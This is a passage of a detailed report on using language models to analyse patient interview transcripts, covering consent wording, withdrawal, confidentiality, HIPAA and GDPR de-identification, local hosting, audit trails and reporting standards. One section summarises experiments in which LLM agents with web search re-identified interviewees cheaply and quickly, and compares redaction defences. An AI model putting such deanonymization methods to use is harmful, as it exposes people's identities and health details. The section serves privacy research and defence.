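| Rutgers | Suggested wording | The AI's task, risks, storage, training use and any right to opt out |

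At Michigan, a team that removes the names from its transcripts and codes them with a university-approved model must describe the model in the consent form. The Colorado Springs FAQ, dated 8 June 2026, advises telling participants about a tool if it interacts with them or their identifiable information, helps to create the study's measures, influences how the study treats them, or increases their risk. The same team could conclude that none of these applies and leave the model out. Patients in identical studies might therefore receive different information.

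Since May 2026, Michigan's application form has asked researchers whether they use AI. Drafting documents or summarising meetings counts as a "no", but analysing research data counts as a "yes", so a team that uses AI to code interviews must answer "yes". The team must also name the type of tool and get approval before changing how it uses AI. These requirements are not absolute, because Michigan's advice on protocols allows for "a justification when disclosure is not appropriate".

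Teachers College advises researchers to tell participants about both transcription and coding, but its sample wording mentions only automated transcription. A researcher who copied the sample unchanged would not tell patients about coding, the part of the analysis that interprets what they said.

The same guidance concerns research with Indigenous people, for whom individual consent may not be enough. A tribal nation may have its own review board, and researchers may need the community's approval before they reuse the data.

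Rutgers provides the most ready-made text, including a sentence on whether a transcription company will train its models on the recordings. But it leaves each researcher to read the company's terms and check that the sentence is true.

### Withdrawing an interview

If the heart failure patient withdraws consent after the analysis has begun, what the team can delete depends on where the interview has been sent.

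| Where the interview has gone | What the team can do |
|---|---|
| The study's files | Delete the recording, transcript, coded passages and unpublished quotations |
| The AI provider's logs | Ask for deletion if the contract allows it, or wait for the provider's deletion date |
| The codebook and themes | Remove codes that rest on this patient alone, then redo the later steps |
| A trained model | Usually nothing |

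The codebook is the hardest of these to handle fairly. If this patient inspired the code "skips diuretic when travelling", the team can delete the passage, but Mina can't forget the idea and will look for it in other interviews. If she finds it there, the code can stay, because other patients now support it. Otherwise the team should drop it, since it would only summarise the deleted interview.

A model makes part of this easier, because the team can merge the remaining codes again in minutes once the interview is removed. But the themes may also change simply because the model gives different answers each time, so someone would have to compare the two versions.

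The patient's words may also have shaped the coding rules. In the Houston heart failure study, a model used two interviews to write the rules for coding all 12. If one of those two patients had withdrawn, the researchers would have needed to rewrite the rules and rerun the analysis to remove that patient's influence.

A trained model, by contrast, has no separate file for each interview. Training spreads the influence of each text across the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its answers, so it is much harder to reverse than to prevent. Rutgers suggests warning people that they typically can't withdraw data after a team has used it for training, and San Diego State expects researchers to tell participants if this is the case.

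The law doesn't guarantee complete deletion. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, patients can stop taking part at any time without penalty, but the consent section gives them no right to have existing data deleted. The GDPR gives people a right to erasure, except when erasure would make the research impossible or seriously impair it.

The EDPB considers that exception easier to justify when a study has few participants and each one strongly affects the result. An interview study may therefore have a better case for refusing than a large survey. But losing one interview in 30 would rarely ruin a study, so a team that refused would need a good reason.

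The fairest approach is to give patients a deadline for withdrawing their interview completely. If a patient withdraws before then, the team deletes the interview and redoes any affected work. After the deadline, the team can still delete the transcript and stop quoting from it in new work, but it can't remove the interview's influence from published findings.

### What patients think about AI

*Do Androids Dream of Lived Experience?* (Lammons, Wallis and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 12 qualitative studies of public attitudes to AI in clinical practice. People liked the prospect of efficient information and real-time health monitoring. They worried about privacy, data protection, reliability, overreliance and the economic effects. The summary doesn't give the number of participants or the share who held each view.

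Those findings are only a rough guide to interviews. Someone might accept a privacy risk in return for better monitoring of their own heart, but when a model codes their interview, they take the risk to save the researchers time. However, a coding mistake can't directly change that patient's treatment, so some people may mind it less. Lammons and colleagues, three professionals in patient involvement and a member of the public, fear that AI's output could replace what patients have to say.

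Teams could learn more by recording how many patients refuse AI analysis of their interviews when they have a real choice. If none of 30 patients refused, the formula for checking quotations would put the upper limit on the refusal rate at about 10%, assuming the 30 were typical. This would leave out anyone who refused the whole study because of the AI.

### A sample consent paragraph

Rutgers recommends writing for a sixth-grade reader, who would be about 11 or 12. For the invented study, the team might write:

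> We would like to use AI to help us study your interview. First, we will take out your name and address, but someone who knows you might still recognise your story. Two AI programs, run by [company A] and [company B], will read a written copy of your interview and suggest short labels for what you said. AI can make mistakes or miss things. Our researchers will check some of the labels and every quote we publish. Our four researchers can see your interview, and a few staff at the two companies might be able to. The companies must delete it within 30 days and may not use it to train AI. We will keep our copy for five years. You can say no to AI and still take part. If you say no, people will do this work instead. Until [date], you can ask us to delete your interview. After that, your ideas may stay in our results.

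The form would then ask for a separate yes or no to three questions:

- May we record your interview?
- May we use AI to study it?
- May we use it in later studies about heart failure?

The consent form doesn't need to ask about using interviews to train AI models, because the team has ruled that out. A European team would also state its legal basis for processing the data and the patient's data rights, and would tell patients if a company processes the interview outside Europe.

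"Some of the labels" is accurate, because Mina and Joe never look at most of them, though it may sound less reassuring than "a researcher will check the AI's work". The 30-day limit and the ban on training must also match the companies' contracts. If a company won't agree to them, the team has to change the paragraph or choose another company.

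## Keeping transcripts confidential when a model processes them

The sample consent form for the invented heart failure study says a few staff at two AI companies might be able to see an interview. If the team pays a company to type up the recordings, the form should mention that company too, because it receives the patient's voice, name and whole story before anyone has removed anything.

| Stage | What it holds | Who might have access |
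|---|---|---|
| Recorder or phone | The patient's voice and everything they said | The interviewer, and anyone who can open the device or its automatic backup |
| Transcription service | The recording and a full transcript | The company's staff and subcontractors, sometimes including human typists |
| Study drive | The recording, the full transcript and the list linking names to study numbers | The research team and the hospital's IT administrators |
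| De-identification | The full and redacted transcripts | The person redacting, or a software company if the tool runs online |
| Model provider | The redacted transcript, the prompt and the model's codes | Some of the company's staff, if the contract lets them investigate faults or misuse |
| Provider's logs and backups | More copies of the same text | The same staff, until the company deletes the copies |
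| Published study | Themes and quotations | Everyone |

A team that runs its model on the hospital's own computer can easily overlook the recordings. If someone transcribed them with an online app, an outside company already has them, and they reveal more than the transcripts. Speech recognition can also run locally. Nahm, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology*, describe a skin clinic that would transcribe dictation on its own machines and keep the encrypted recordings for a fixed period so that staff could check the text.

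Researchers have the least control over the provider's logs. Deleting a conversation from the screen doesn't necessarily delete the provider's copy, and a court can order a provider to keep records it would otherwise erase. *Guardrails and guidance*, a blog post by the NHS team Transformation Partners in Health and Care, advises researchers to find out where a tool processes and stores data before they use it. They should also ask whether the provider keeps text longer if its safety filters flag it, because interviews about suicide or drug misuse could trigger them.

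### Why removing names isn't enough

De-identification means removing or altering details that could reveal who a participant is. Suppose another patient in the invented study has amyloidosis, a rare disease in which abnormal protein builds up in organs such as the heart. Here is part of the interview, with three ways of redacting it:

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | "I drove the number 9 bus in Millbrook for thirty-one years, and you can't pull over every time you need the toilet, so I used to leave out the water pill. Then my brother Frank collapsed at my daughter's wedding. He had amyloidosis like me, and he'd left his out too. I haven't missed one since." |
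| Names removed | "I drove the number 9 bus in [town] for thirty-one years, and you can't pull over every time you need the toilet, so I used to leave out the water pill. Then my brother [name] collapsed at my daughter's wedding. He had amyloidosis like me, and he'd left his out too. I haven't missed one since." |
| Details generalised | "I had a driving job for decades, and you can't pull over every time you need the toilet, so I used to leave out the water pill. Then a relative collapsed at a family event. They had the same condition as me, and they'd left theirs out too. I haven't missed one since." |
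| Heavily redacted | "I used to leave out the water pill. [Details removed.] I haven't missed one since." |

Removing names does very little to hide a patient whose transcript mentions both a rare disease and an occupation. Suppose that in a region of a million adults, one in 500 has driven a bus for a living and one in 20,000 has amyloidosis. If the two are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.1, so a patient who fits is probably the only one. Someone who attended an event the patient describes, such as a wedding, would also recognise the story.

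The generalised version keeps the two most useful facts, why the patient skipped the pill and why they stopped skipping it. It loses the diagnosis, so the team can't compare patients with amyloidosis to the rest. The heavily redacted version is much safer but nearly useless. A model would probably code it as "improved adherence", and the hospital would learn nothing about drivers who can't stop for a toilet or about the fright that changed this patient's mind.

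Automated tools mostly look for names, dates, places and numbers, and they can miss even those. According to *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026), one model trained on a standard set of clinical notes found only 39% of the names in a separate set of nursing notes, while simpler dictionary-based tools found 97% of them. Teams should therefore test a tool on their own transcripts.

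Language models can also redact transcripts. In Adeseye, Isoaho and colleagues' *Local Language Models for Context-Aware Adaptive Anonymization of Sensitive Text* (2026), a locally run version of Phi, Microsoft's family of small models, found over 91% of the sensitive data in interview transcripts. At that rate, it could still miss three or four details in a transcript that contains 40. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025) warns that incorrect de-identification may also change clinically relevant facts, as might happen if a tool mistook "Parkinson's" for a surname.

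### Experiments on identifying interviewees

In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, including 125 with scientists, after redacting some details. Researchers soon tested whether language models with web search could identify the interviewees.

In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) focused on 24 scientists who had mentioned published work. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tried to identify 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) examined all 1,250 interviews. They then had a model write 822 synthetic interviews based on real people, so that they would know the right answers.

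| Study | Interviews | Identified |
|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 with scientists | 6 (25%) |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 with scientists | 9 (27%) |
| Wen and Li | All 1,250 | 43 (3.4%) |
| Wen and Li | 822 synthetic | 47% to 48% for each of the five best model set-ups |

The percentages vary so much mainly because the researchers chose different interviews. As a share of all 125 scientists, the first two results are only 5% and 7%. The synthetic interviews were based on people who had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to pages about their lives, and Wen and Li warn against treating their results as a rate for the general population.

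The matches to real interviews are also uncertain, because the researchers checked them by hand, not with the interviewees. Li counted some interviews as identified after finding the paper a scientist had described, but the interviewee could be any of several authors on such a paper. Lermen and colleagues judged that two of the 11 names their system produced were wrong.

None of the interviewees was speaking as a patient. Scientists usually publish their projects, while most people's heart failure isn't mentioned online. The risk of identification is therefore probably lower for a typical patient, but it could be high for someone with a fundraising page, a blog about their illness or a brother whose collapse made the local news.

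The most worrying result is that each of Li's attempts to identify an interviewee took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50, so a curious person no longer needs much skill or patience to do it. Good interviewing can increase the risk. In several of the interviews that Li identified, the scientist revealed the decisive details only in answer to follow-up questions.

A wrong match from a patient interview could also do harm by linking a stranger to an illness. When the right person appeared in the search results but the model chose a different answer, it named another specific person 82% of the time.

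When Li told Anthropic about the matches, Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and described its redaction as a courtesy, "not a privacy safeguard". A hospital couldn't give that answer if it had promised confidentiality.

### What better redaction costs

Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, measured the trade-off on 53 of the real interviews that a model had already linked to one person or a small group. They redacted the interviews in various ways and had three models try again to identify the speakers. They also measured how many links survived between facts about a person and what that person had said, such as the link between "drives a bus" and "leaves out the water pill".

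| Redaction | Still identified, out of 53 | Links kept |
|---|---|---|
| Standard masking of names and similar details | 26 to 40 | 96% |
| One rewrite by a model, with brief instructions | 11 to 18 | 87% |
| One rewrite by a model, with detailed instructions | 23 to 33 | 97% |
| AURA, which looks for identifying details in each interview and rewrites them | 0 to 7 | 72% to 76% |
| Word-by-word replacement at the strictest setting | 0 | 0% |

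AURA is Li, Wen and Li's own system. When they scored only what people had said, without the speaker's background, AURA kept 96% to 98% of it, so most of the loss was in the connection between a remark and the speaker's circumstances. That loss matters a lot if the finding is that drivers skip the water pill, though it may not matter for a list of common complaints.

Wen and Li also tried replacing true details with plausible false ones. On 143 synthetic interviews that at least one model had identified before, this cut the models' average success rate from 75% to 34%, compared with 62% for standard masking. But some models noticed the contradictions and dismissed them as transcription errors. False details are also risky in research. If Joe turns the bus driver into an office worker, the remark about pulling over no longer makes sense.

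Li is an author of three of these four papers, and all four rely on the Anthropic interviews to some extent, so they are not fully independent. Still, Lermen and colleagues, a separate team, got a similar result for scientists. A hospital shouldn't describe a detailed transcript as anonymous just because someone has removed the names.

### The two HIPAA routes

HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, applies to most healthcare providers, to health plans and to companies that handle patient information for them. It may not cover a university researcher who recruits patients through a poster, but the promises on the consent form still apply.

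HIPAA offers two ways to de-identify information, which HHS explains in its official guidance:

- **Safe Harbor:** The hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, places smaller than a state (apart from some three-digit ZIP codes), exact dates, ages over 89, phone numbers and voice prints. It must remove these for relatives, household members and employers too. It also must not actually know that someone could use what remains to identify the patient.
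- **Expert Determination:** A person with suitable statistical knowledge concludes that the risk of an expected recipient identifying the patient is very small, even with other reasonably available information, and documents the reasons.

Jobs, diagnoses and weddings aren't on the Safe Harbor list, but its last item, any other unique identifying characteristic, could well cover the bus driver's story. The actual-knowledge rule could also apply, since Mina would know that people in Millbrook might recognise the story. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) gives the example of children with cancer, for whom a named specialist hospital, a rare diagnosis and a treatment date can together point to one child.

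Expert Determination suits interviews better because the expert can consider the whole story and who will receive it. But the experiments make the expert's job harder, because "reasonably available information" now arguably includes anything a model can find in four minutes.

HHS says that both of HIPAA's de-identification methods leave a small risk of identification and make the data less informative. Once a hospital has properly de-identified information, HIPAA no longer restricts what the hospital does with it.

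### When a hospital needs a business associate agreement

A business associate is an outside person or company that handles protected health information on behalf of a hospital or health plan, for certain purposes. The two sides must sign an agreement about how the company will use and protect the information. Whether a model provider needs one depends on what it receives and why:

| Situation | Is an agreement required? |
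|---|---|
| A company de-identifies transcripts for the hospital | Yes, and it must specifically allow de-identification |
| A company's model analyses identifiable interviews to improve the hospital's own services | Yes |
| The hospital gives identifiable transcripts to a researcher for a study | No, but the disclosure needs another legal route |
| A company receives only properly de-identified transcripts | No |
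| The hospital runs the model on its own computers | No, if no outside company can access the transcripts |

In the third row, a hospital doesn't need a business associate contract even if it hired the researcher, according to HHS's *Is a business associate contract required* (2002). It does need the patient's written authorization, an approved exception such as a waiver, or a data use agreement for a limited data set, which leaves out the most direct identifiers. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *HIPAA Questions and Answers Relating to Research* adds that a clinical trial's authorization form must list everyone who will receive patients' information. If an ethics committee waives authorization, the waiver application must list them instead.

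HHS wrote that answer about researchers, long before language models were used to analyze interviews. An AI company that codes identifiable transcripts for a study may not count as a researcher, so the hospital should ask its privacy office. Signing an agreement is the cautious choice, and HHS allows hospitals to sign one with a researcher even when HIPAA doesn't require it.

### Anonymised and pseudonymised data in Europe

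The GDPR treats a transcript as anonymous only if nobody can identify the patient by any means they are reasonably likely to use. It has no list of 18 identifiers to check against. A transcript with a study number instead of a name counts as pseudonymised, not anonymous, as long as the hospital keeps the list linking numbers to names. The hospital must store that list separately and securely.

The same file can therefore have a different legal status in the United States and Europe. HIPAA lets a hospital keep a code for re-identifying patients and still call the transcripts de-identified, as long as the code isn't based on information about the patient and the hospital doesn't reveal how it works. A European hospital with the same code and transcripts holds pseudonymised data, which the GDPR still covers. Transcripts described as "de-identified" in an American paper may therefore not count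 as "anonymous" in Europe.

A model provider could identify the bus driver from the transcript without the hospital's list, so the hospital should assume that the GDPR still covers the transcript when the provider has it. The hospital therefore needs a contract that allows the provider to process the text only on the hospital's instructions, and a valid legal basis for sending the text outside Europe.

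### Choosing where to run the model

| Option | Where the text goes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer chatbot | A company's servers, under its standard terms | The company may keep the text or train on it, depending on the terms and settings |
| Contracted service with limited retention | A company's servers, under terms the hospital has agreed | The hospital has to rely on the company to follow the contract |
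| University-run service | The university's computers, or a company's servers behind a university login | Researchers may not know which |
| Local open-weight model | A computer that the team or hospital controls | The team has to secure the computer, and the model may be weaker |

Researchers shouldn't put patient interviews into a consumer chatbot. Turning off training in the settings helps, but it doesn't give the hospital a contract or a deletion date that it can enforce.

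For confidentiality, a contracted service is much better than one used without a contract. Nahm and colleagues note that OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon offer business associate agreements with some of their paid services. Some hospitals can't use these services, because many data agreements and institutional policies forbid sending clinical notes to any outside model.

A university login doesn't guarantee that transcripts stay on the university's servers, so researchers should ask who runs the model. Versa, the private system that Pechilis and colleagues used for the fistula interviews, ran on GPT-4o. Companies don't usually let customers run closed models like GPT-4o themselves, so the interviews probably went to an outside company's servers, though presumably under a contract.

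Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without sending text to its developer. Nahm and colleagues estimate that a computer that can run models with 14 to 33 billion parameters cost about $2,000 to $3,500 in early 2026. They put cloud subscriptions suitable for patient data at $30 to $60 per person per month, so the four researchers in the invented study would pay $2,880 to $5,760 over two years.

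Larger models need more memory. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 GB at two bytes per parameter. Compressing each parameter to half a byte reduces this to about 35 GB but can make the model worse at subtle reasoning. Nahm and colleagues list Mistral Large 3, which has 675 billion parameters, as needing only 40 to 60 GB. They seem to have counted mainly the 41 billion parameters the model uses at one time. All 675 billion normally have to be in memory, which takes nearly 340 GB even at half a byte each, so a hospital should check the total memory requirement before buying a machine.

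### Open models on patients' own words

In *Advancing the science of qualitative patient preference assessment using large language models*, Grover, Krebs and colleagues (2026) ran a 70-billion-parameter model locally because their privacy rules required it. They used Hermes 3, a 2024 version of Meta's Llama 3.1, to analyse five focus groups in which 28 Canadians with a history of cancer discussed sharing their health data for research. Participants worried about data breaches and about insurers and drug companies seeing their records.

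The original researchers had replaced participants' names with labels such as "[PARTICIPANT 1]" and stored the key on a separate encrypted drive. If they changed nothing else, the transcripts probably still contained many identifying details, which is a good reason to keep them in-house.

Grover and colleagues tried three sets of prompts and compared the model's themes with the published themes from human analysis. The median overlap, measured by Jaccard similarity, ranged from 0.46 to 0.64. The prompts that told the model to keep going until it found nothing new did best. The worst set produced findings that were not in the human analysis.

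Misra and colleagues (2026) tested two other open models from 2024, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, on interviews with 34 patients. Two researchers had already analysed the interviews by hand. Llama 3.1 produced 829 codes inductively and 1,042 deductively, while Gemma 2 produced 715 and 723. Only about 45% of the models' codes gave meaningful context, and 22% to 39% were duplicates. If the 45% applied to Llama 3.1's 1,042 codes, someone would have had to discard or rework about 570 of them.

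Neither study ran a leading commercial model on the same transcripts, so the results don't show how much quality a team loses by running a model locally. Open models have also improved a lot since 2024. Ngo and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released in 2025, in a tool designed for a computer with 16 GB of memory. A hospital could test a current open model on a few transcripts its researchers have already coded before deciding whether it needs an outside company.

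### What local processing doesn't protect

Running the model locally keeps the transcript out of a provider's logs and training data and away from its staff. It also avoids sending the text abroad, and changes in a company's terms can't affect the transcript. But this is only true if the software works offline, because a local model with web search can still send details from an interview to a search engine.

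Local processing doesn't protect against people who already have access. In Wen and Li's tests, three open-weight models identified 15% to 28% of the synthetic interviewees without searching the web, apparently from what they had learned in training. Disconnecting a computer from the internet therefore doesn't make a transcript anonymous, although those interviewees had a public presence that most patients lack.

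The team's own mistakes can be just as damaging as a provider's. In 2023, Microsoft researchers exposed 38 terabytes of private data, including over 30,000 internal messages, through a misconfigured sharing link. The cause was ordinary file sharing, and a hospital could make the same mistake with its own drive, although Transformation Partners in Health and Care cites the leak as a risk of uploading interviews to AI tools. Local tools may also leave copies of a transcript in chat histories, temporary files and backups, which the team also has to delete when a patient withdraws.

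Readers of the published paper could also identify the bus driver, wherever the model ran. If one quotation from "Participant 14" mentions the number 9 bus and another mentions the wedding, a reader could combine the two details and work out who the driver is. The team could leave the participant number off the riskier quotation, use the generalised wording and say so, or show the patient both quotations before publication and ask whether people would know who said them.

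## Who answers for the findings and what they must record

Suppose the invented heart failure study wrongly reports that patients forget their water pills, and the hospital spends a year sending them phone reminders. The researchers who put their names to the study answer for that mistake. They can't blame the model, which can't correct the paper or explain the error to the hospital. They also can't blame Mina just because she was the last person to see the code.

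Several other people and organisations might have stopped the mistake, but each of them sees only part of the work.

| Who | What they can realistically detect | What they will probably miss | Authority they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal investigator | Skipped checks, and conclusions that go beyond the themes | Wrong codes, unless they read transcripts | To delay publication |
| Qualitative lead | Codes and themes that don't fit the passages | Blind spots in their own codebook | To reject or rebuild any theme |
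| Clinical expert | Implausible claims and unsafe recommendations | Plausible themes with no support | To block a recommendation |
| Independent verifier | Altered quotations, and errors in a random sample | Rare omissions | To see every transcript and report directly to the investigator |
| Ethics committee | A weak plan for consent, confidentiality or checking | Errors in the analysis, which comes later | To require changes to the plan |
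| Sponsor | Missing records and departures from the protocol | Errors that favour its product | To inspect records, but not to remove themes |
| Journal | Missing methods, and claims without quotations | Convincing fabricated quotations | To ask for records or reject the paper |
| Model provider | Faults and changes in its own service | Whether a code fits what a patient said | To warn customers about faults |

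Normally, only the researchers and the verifier read the transcripts. If they approve a well-written theme that the transcripts don't support, a journal's reviewers are unlikely to notice.

In a small team, one person often has several of these jobs. The senior analyst in the heart failure study is both principal investigator and qualitative lead, and would rule on objections to their own themes. An analyst from another department could act as verifier. The team has to arrange this before the first interview, because the consent form allows only four researchers to see the transcripts.

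### The authority to reject a theme

Kempny and colleagues found that people verified the model's output in 97% of the studies they reviewed, but those people could not necessarily reject a theme. In Houston, the medical students could object to the analysis of a single interview but had no say in the final codebook.

A reviewer needs access to the transcripts, paid time to read them, and a written rule about what happens after an objection. In the heart failure study, anyone on the team could point to a passage that contradicted a theme, and the theme would stay out of the draft until the senior analyst replied in writing. If Mina still disagreed, the verifier would read the passages and decide, or the paper would report both readings. Mina shouldn't have to propose a replacement in order to reject a theme.

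The pharmacist's authority should be different. If the team recommends moving the water pill to the evening, the pharmacist can block that as unsafe for some patients. But the pharmacist shouldn't be able to delete a theme just because it describes patients doing something medically unwise.

The sponsor's influence over the findings needs the tightest limits. If a drug company pays for the study and patients say they skip its pill on purpose, the company has a reason to prefer the label "forgets doses". It can comment on the draft, but the contract should bar it from removing a theme.

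### An audit trail from theme to transcript

An audit trail is a record that lets a reader trace a theme back through its codes to the passages, prompts and human decisions behind it. Software for coding by hand, such as NVivo, already links codes to passages. In *Automated Thematic Analysis for Clinical Qualitative Data*, Yi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) describe a system that keeps similar links when a model does the whole analysis. They released it in March 2026 and tested it with GPT-4o mini, which was already an old model.

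The software first divides each transcript into numbered speaking turns. The model picks out quotations and codes them, then groups the codes into subthemes and the subthemes into themes. Each item gets a permanent ID and links to the items above and below it. A reader can start from the theme "Communication challenges in healthcare" and follow the links down to, say, quotation 47 in turn 15 of transcript 3.

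The system also keeps a ledger of everything its agents do. Each entry records the agent's role, the action (such as merging, splitting or deleting), the items before and after, a justification and the time. In the heart failure study, an entry might show the model merging "skips diuretic when travelling" and "misses evening tablets" into "forgets doses", because both "describe missed medication". A reader would see from that entry where the analysis went wrong. The justification is less reliable than the rest of the entry because it is only the model's account of why it merged the codes.

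The ledger records the model's actions but not people's. Yi and colleagues leave human checkpoints to future work, so a clinical team would have to add its own decisions to the ledger.

### How the system revises its codebook

A codebook that a model writes from a few passages may not fit the rest of the interviews, so the system draws more passages, merges overlapping codes and adds missing ones for up to 10 rounds. To test whether the codebook fit new passages, Yi and colleagues held back a fifth of each dataset and had the model code it using only a codebook built from the rest.

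They averaged five measures into a score from 0 to 1. The measures were the share of codes the model used on the new text, how well those codes described it, how fully they covered it, how little the codes overlapped, and how similar the pattern of codes was in the old and new text.

| Dataset | First codebook | Best codebook | Best of six other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 focus groups with parents of children with a rare heart defect | 0.471 | 0.509 | 0.493 |
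| 28 transcripts from families affected by single-ventricle heart disease | 0.632 | 0.688 | 0.501 |
| 163 YouTube videos, mostly on productivity and business | 0.469 | 0.533 | 0.504 |
| 3,553 Reddit posts from forums about stress | 0.414 | 0.462 | 0.458 |
| 15 interviews with academics about sharing data | 0.564 | 0.571 | 0.629 |

The best codebook beat the other methods on four of the five datasets, while the first codebook did so on only one. But Yi and colleagues identified the best round afterwards by its score on the held-back text. The highest of several scores will usually beat the first even if the later rounds are no better on average, so the table probably overstates how much the revisions helped. GPT-4o mini also scored the codes on two of the five measures, though it had helped to write them.

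The method works against rare findings too. If only one patient skips a pill to catch a bus, a code for this probably won't apply to the held-back interviews, and an unused code lowers the score. The system's clean-up step also merges rare codes into broader ones and drops those that have no broader code to join. A reader who follows the links down from a finished theme will never reach a dropped code, and would have to start from the transcript or a list of deletions to find it.

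### Why a traceable theme can still be wrong

Yi and colleagues compared the system's themes with experts' themes for the two sets of heart disease transcripts. They matched each system theme to the closest expert theme, and the average cosine similarity was 0.487 for the parents' focus groups and 0.494 for the single-ventricle families.

The best match, at 0.726, was between the model's theme "Communication challenges in healthcare" and the experts' theme that poor communication disrupts continuity of care. Another pair scored 0.558, although "balancing caregiving and professional responsibilities" has little to do with "partnership with the care team". The model's themes also tended to be vaguer than the experts'. For example, it produced "parenting and family dynamics" where the experts had described how a parent's role changes as the child moves to a new stage of care.

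These averages leave out the human themes that the model missed. The eight model themes from the parents' focus groups were closest to only six different human themes. If the experts' list had the same 12 themes as earlier tests on these focus groups, half of those themes had no counterpart among the model's.

The paper's demonstration of traceability contains what looks like a coding error. It follows the theme "Emotional and psychological impacts" to a subtheme about the need for counselling, then to the code "Proactive information acquisition for child health decisions". Under that code, a parent says that "the counseling should be mandatory for the child or for the family". The quotation can be traced back to the theme, but the code doesn't fit it, because the parent is asking for counselling, not describing a search for information.

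Links to the transcript make checking much faster, because a reviewer can open it at the right line and read what comes before and after. In the Ugandan fistula study, a link could have led a reviewer to the remark about suicide that the model left out.

### What a study should record

For the heart failure study, the record might look like this, with invented figures:

| Record | Example |
|---|---|
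| Model version | The full version name of both models, and whether Joe used a website or a programming interface |
| Date | 3 to 5 March, for all 18 transcripts |
| Prompts | The exact final wording, any standing instructions, and the versions Joe tried in the pilot |
| Settings | Randomness, length limits, number of runs, and whether the model remembered earlier sessions |
| Data exposure | Redacted transcripts sent to two companies, with deletion due after 30 days |
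| Rejected outputs | 41 codes the team dropped, with a reason for each |
| Human changes | "Forgets doses" changed to "skips doses on purpose" by Mina, with the words that justified it |
| Disagreements | 150 passages on which the models differed, and six that Mina and Joe couldn't settle |
| Error rates | Wrong or missing codes in seven of the 60 randomly chosen passages, and no errors in 60 quotations |

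The team should record the exact model and version it used, not just "ChatGPT". Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues point out in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* that this name covers several models, each with dated versions, and that companies don't have to disclose changes to them. The team should also say when a setting isn't available. For example, GPT-5 doesn't let users adjust its randomness.

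Even a full record may not let anyone repeat the analysis. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to reproduce published software engineering studies. Of the 18 papers that used OpenAI models and shared their materials, only five had materials complete enough to run, and none of those five could be fully reproduced. Companies also retire models, but none of the four reporting checklists compared in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) covers whether a model is due for retirement or what the researchers will do afterwards. The team should therefore save the model's original output so a reader can check the analysis without rerunning it.

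Teams are most likely to leave out the rejected outputs, because they don't appear in the findings. But a model that had 41 of its 50 suggested codes rejected was much less useful than one that had 41 of 450 rejected. The University of Göttingen's *AI Disclosure for Qualitative Research* includes rejected suggestions in its sample statement, along with the tool, the task, the data the tool received, the human checks and the effect on the findings.

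The full record contains patients' words, so the team has to protect it the same way it protects the transcripts and remove a patient's passages if that patient withdraws. The published version can leave out the passages and still include everything in the table.

### Which reporting standards are requirements

The main checklist for interview studies is COREQ, from 2007. According to Fehring, Frings and colleagues, in *Extension of the Consolidated Criteria for Reporting Qualitative Research Guideline*, only one of its items covers a language model. That item is "What software, if applicable, was used to manage the data?", and a team could satisfy it by answering "ChatGPT".

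Fehring and colleagues are developing a COREQ extension for language models and planned to finish it by December 2025. A 2026 conference abstract, *COREQ+LLM*, reports a panel of 141 experts but still calls the guideline "emerging". In late November 2026, the journal's list of works citing the extension's protocol didn't include a finished checklist, so the extension is probably not out yet.

Feuerriegel and colleagues' checklist, GUIDE-LLM, is ready to use. More than two-thirds of an expert panel voted for each of its 14 items, which cover the model's exact version, access date, settings, prompts, handling of sensitive data and human validation. Assessing the model for bias is optional because it didn't get enough votes. That is a weakness for interview studies, since a model may misread some groups of patients more than others. The checklist also has no separate items for rejected outputs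 or disagreements between reviewers.

| Standard | Must a clinical interview study follow it? |
|---|---|
| COREQ | Only if the journal or funder asks for it |
| COREQ+LLM | No, it is still in development |
| GUIDE-LLM | No, unless a journal adopts it |
| Baltes and colleagues' guidelines | No, they are for software engineering |
| The journal's own AI policy | Yes, to publish there |
| The protocol the ethics committee approved | Yes |

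Baltes and colleagues separate what researchers "must" do from what they "should" do, but even the "must" items aren't binding until a journal or conference enforces them. They give one example of a binding rule, the 2026 authorship policy of the ACM, a computing society, which requires authors to disclose AI they used in the research itself. Many medical journals also require authors to declare AI use, but Kempny and colleagues note that these policies are generic and don't address qualitative methods.

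Voluntary reporting hasn't worked well. In Kempny and colleagues' review, 34 of the 75 studies (45%) didn't report whether the researchers used a model through a website, through a programming interface or on their own computers. Readers of those studies can't tell whether the participants' words went to an outside company.

### When interviews support a medicine

A hospital that interviews patients to improve its discharge service is doing exploratory research. If the analysis misses a theme, the hospital may leave a problem unfixed until a patient or nurse raises it again. Medicines regulators do not normally look at the analysis.

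Suppose a company is testing a pill that combines several heart failure drugs and interviews patients to help write a questionnaire for the trial. If the model drops the remark about the bus, the questionnaire won't ask about skipping pills before travelling. The trial can't show whether the new pill helps with that problem, however many patients it enrols. The company will probably test the wording on more patients, but those interviews mainly check the questions it has already written.

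Regulators pay close attention to such questionnaires. For the US Food and Drug Administration's *Assessment of the Use of Patient Experience Data in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026), the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton held focus groups with 101 agency staff and examined 800 approved submissions. Of the 230 new-drug reviews that mentioned patient experience data, 80% mentioned questionnaires or other reports from patients themselves, and 7% mentioned qualitative studies that the applicant had submitted.

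FDA staff said that early in development they use patient interviews to understand a disease and help shape the trial. Once a company applies for approval, they assess the interviews more strictly, as evidence. They complained of poor interview design and unclear claims that further interviews would have added nothing new. Some companies had asked the FDA which questions to ask patients but never submitted the interview guide, so reviewers couldn't tell whether those questions had been asked. If a company used a model and didn't keep its prompts and rejected codes, reviewers would similarly be unable to check how it had analyzed the interviews.

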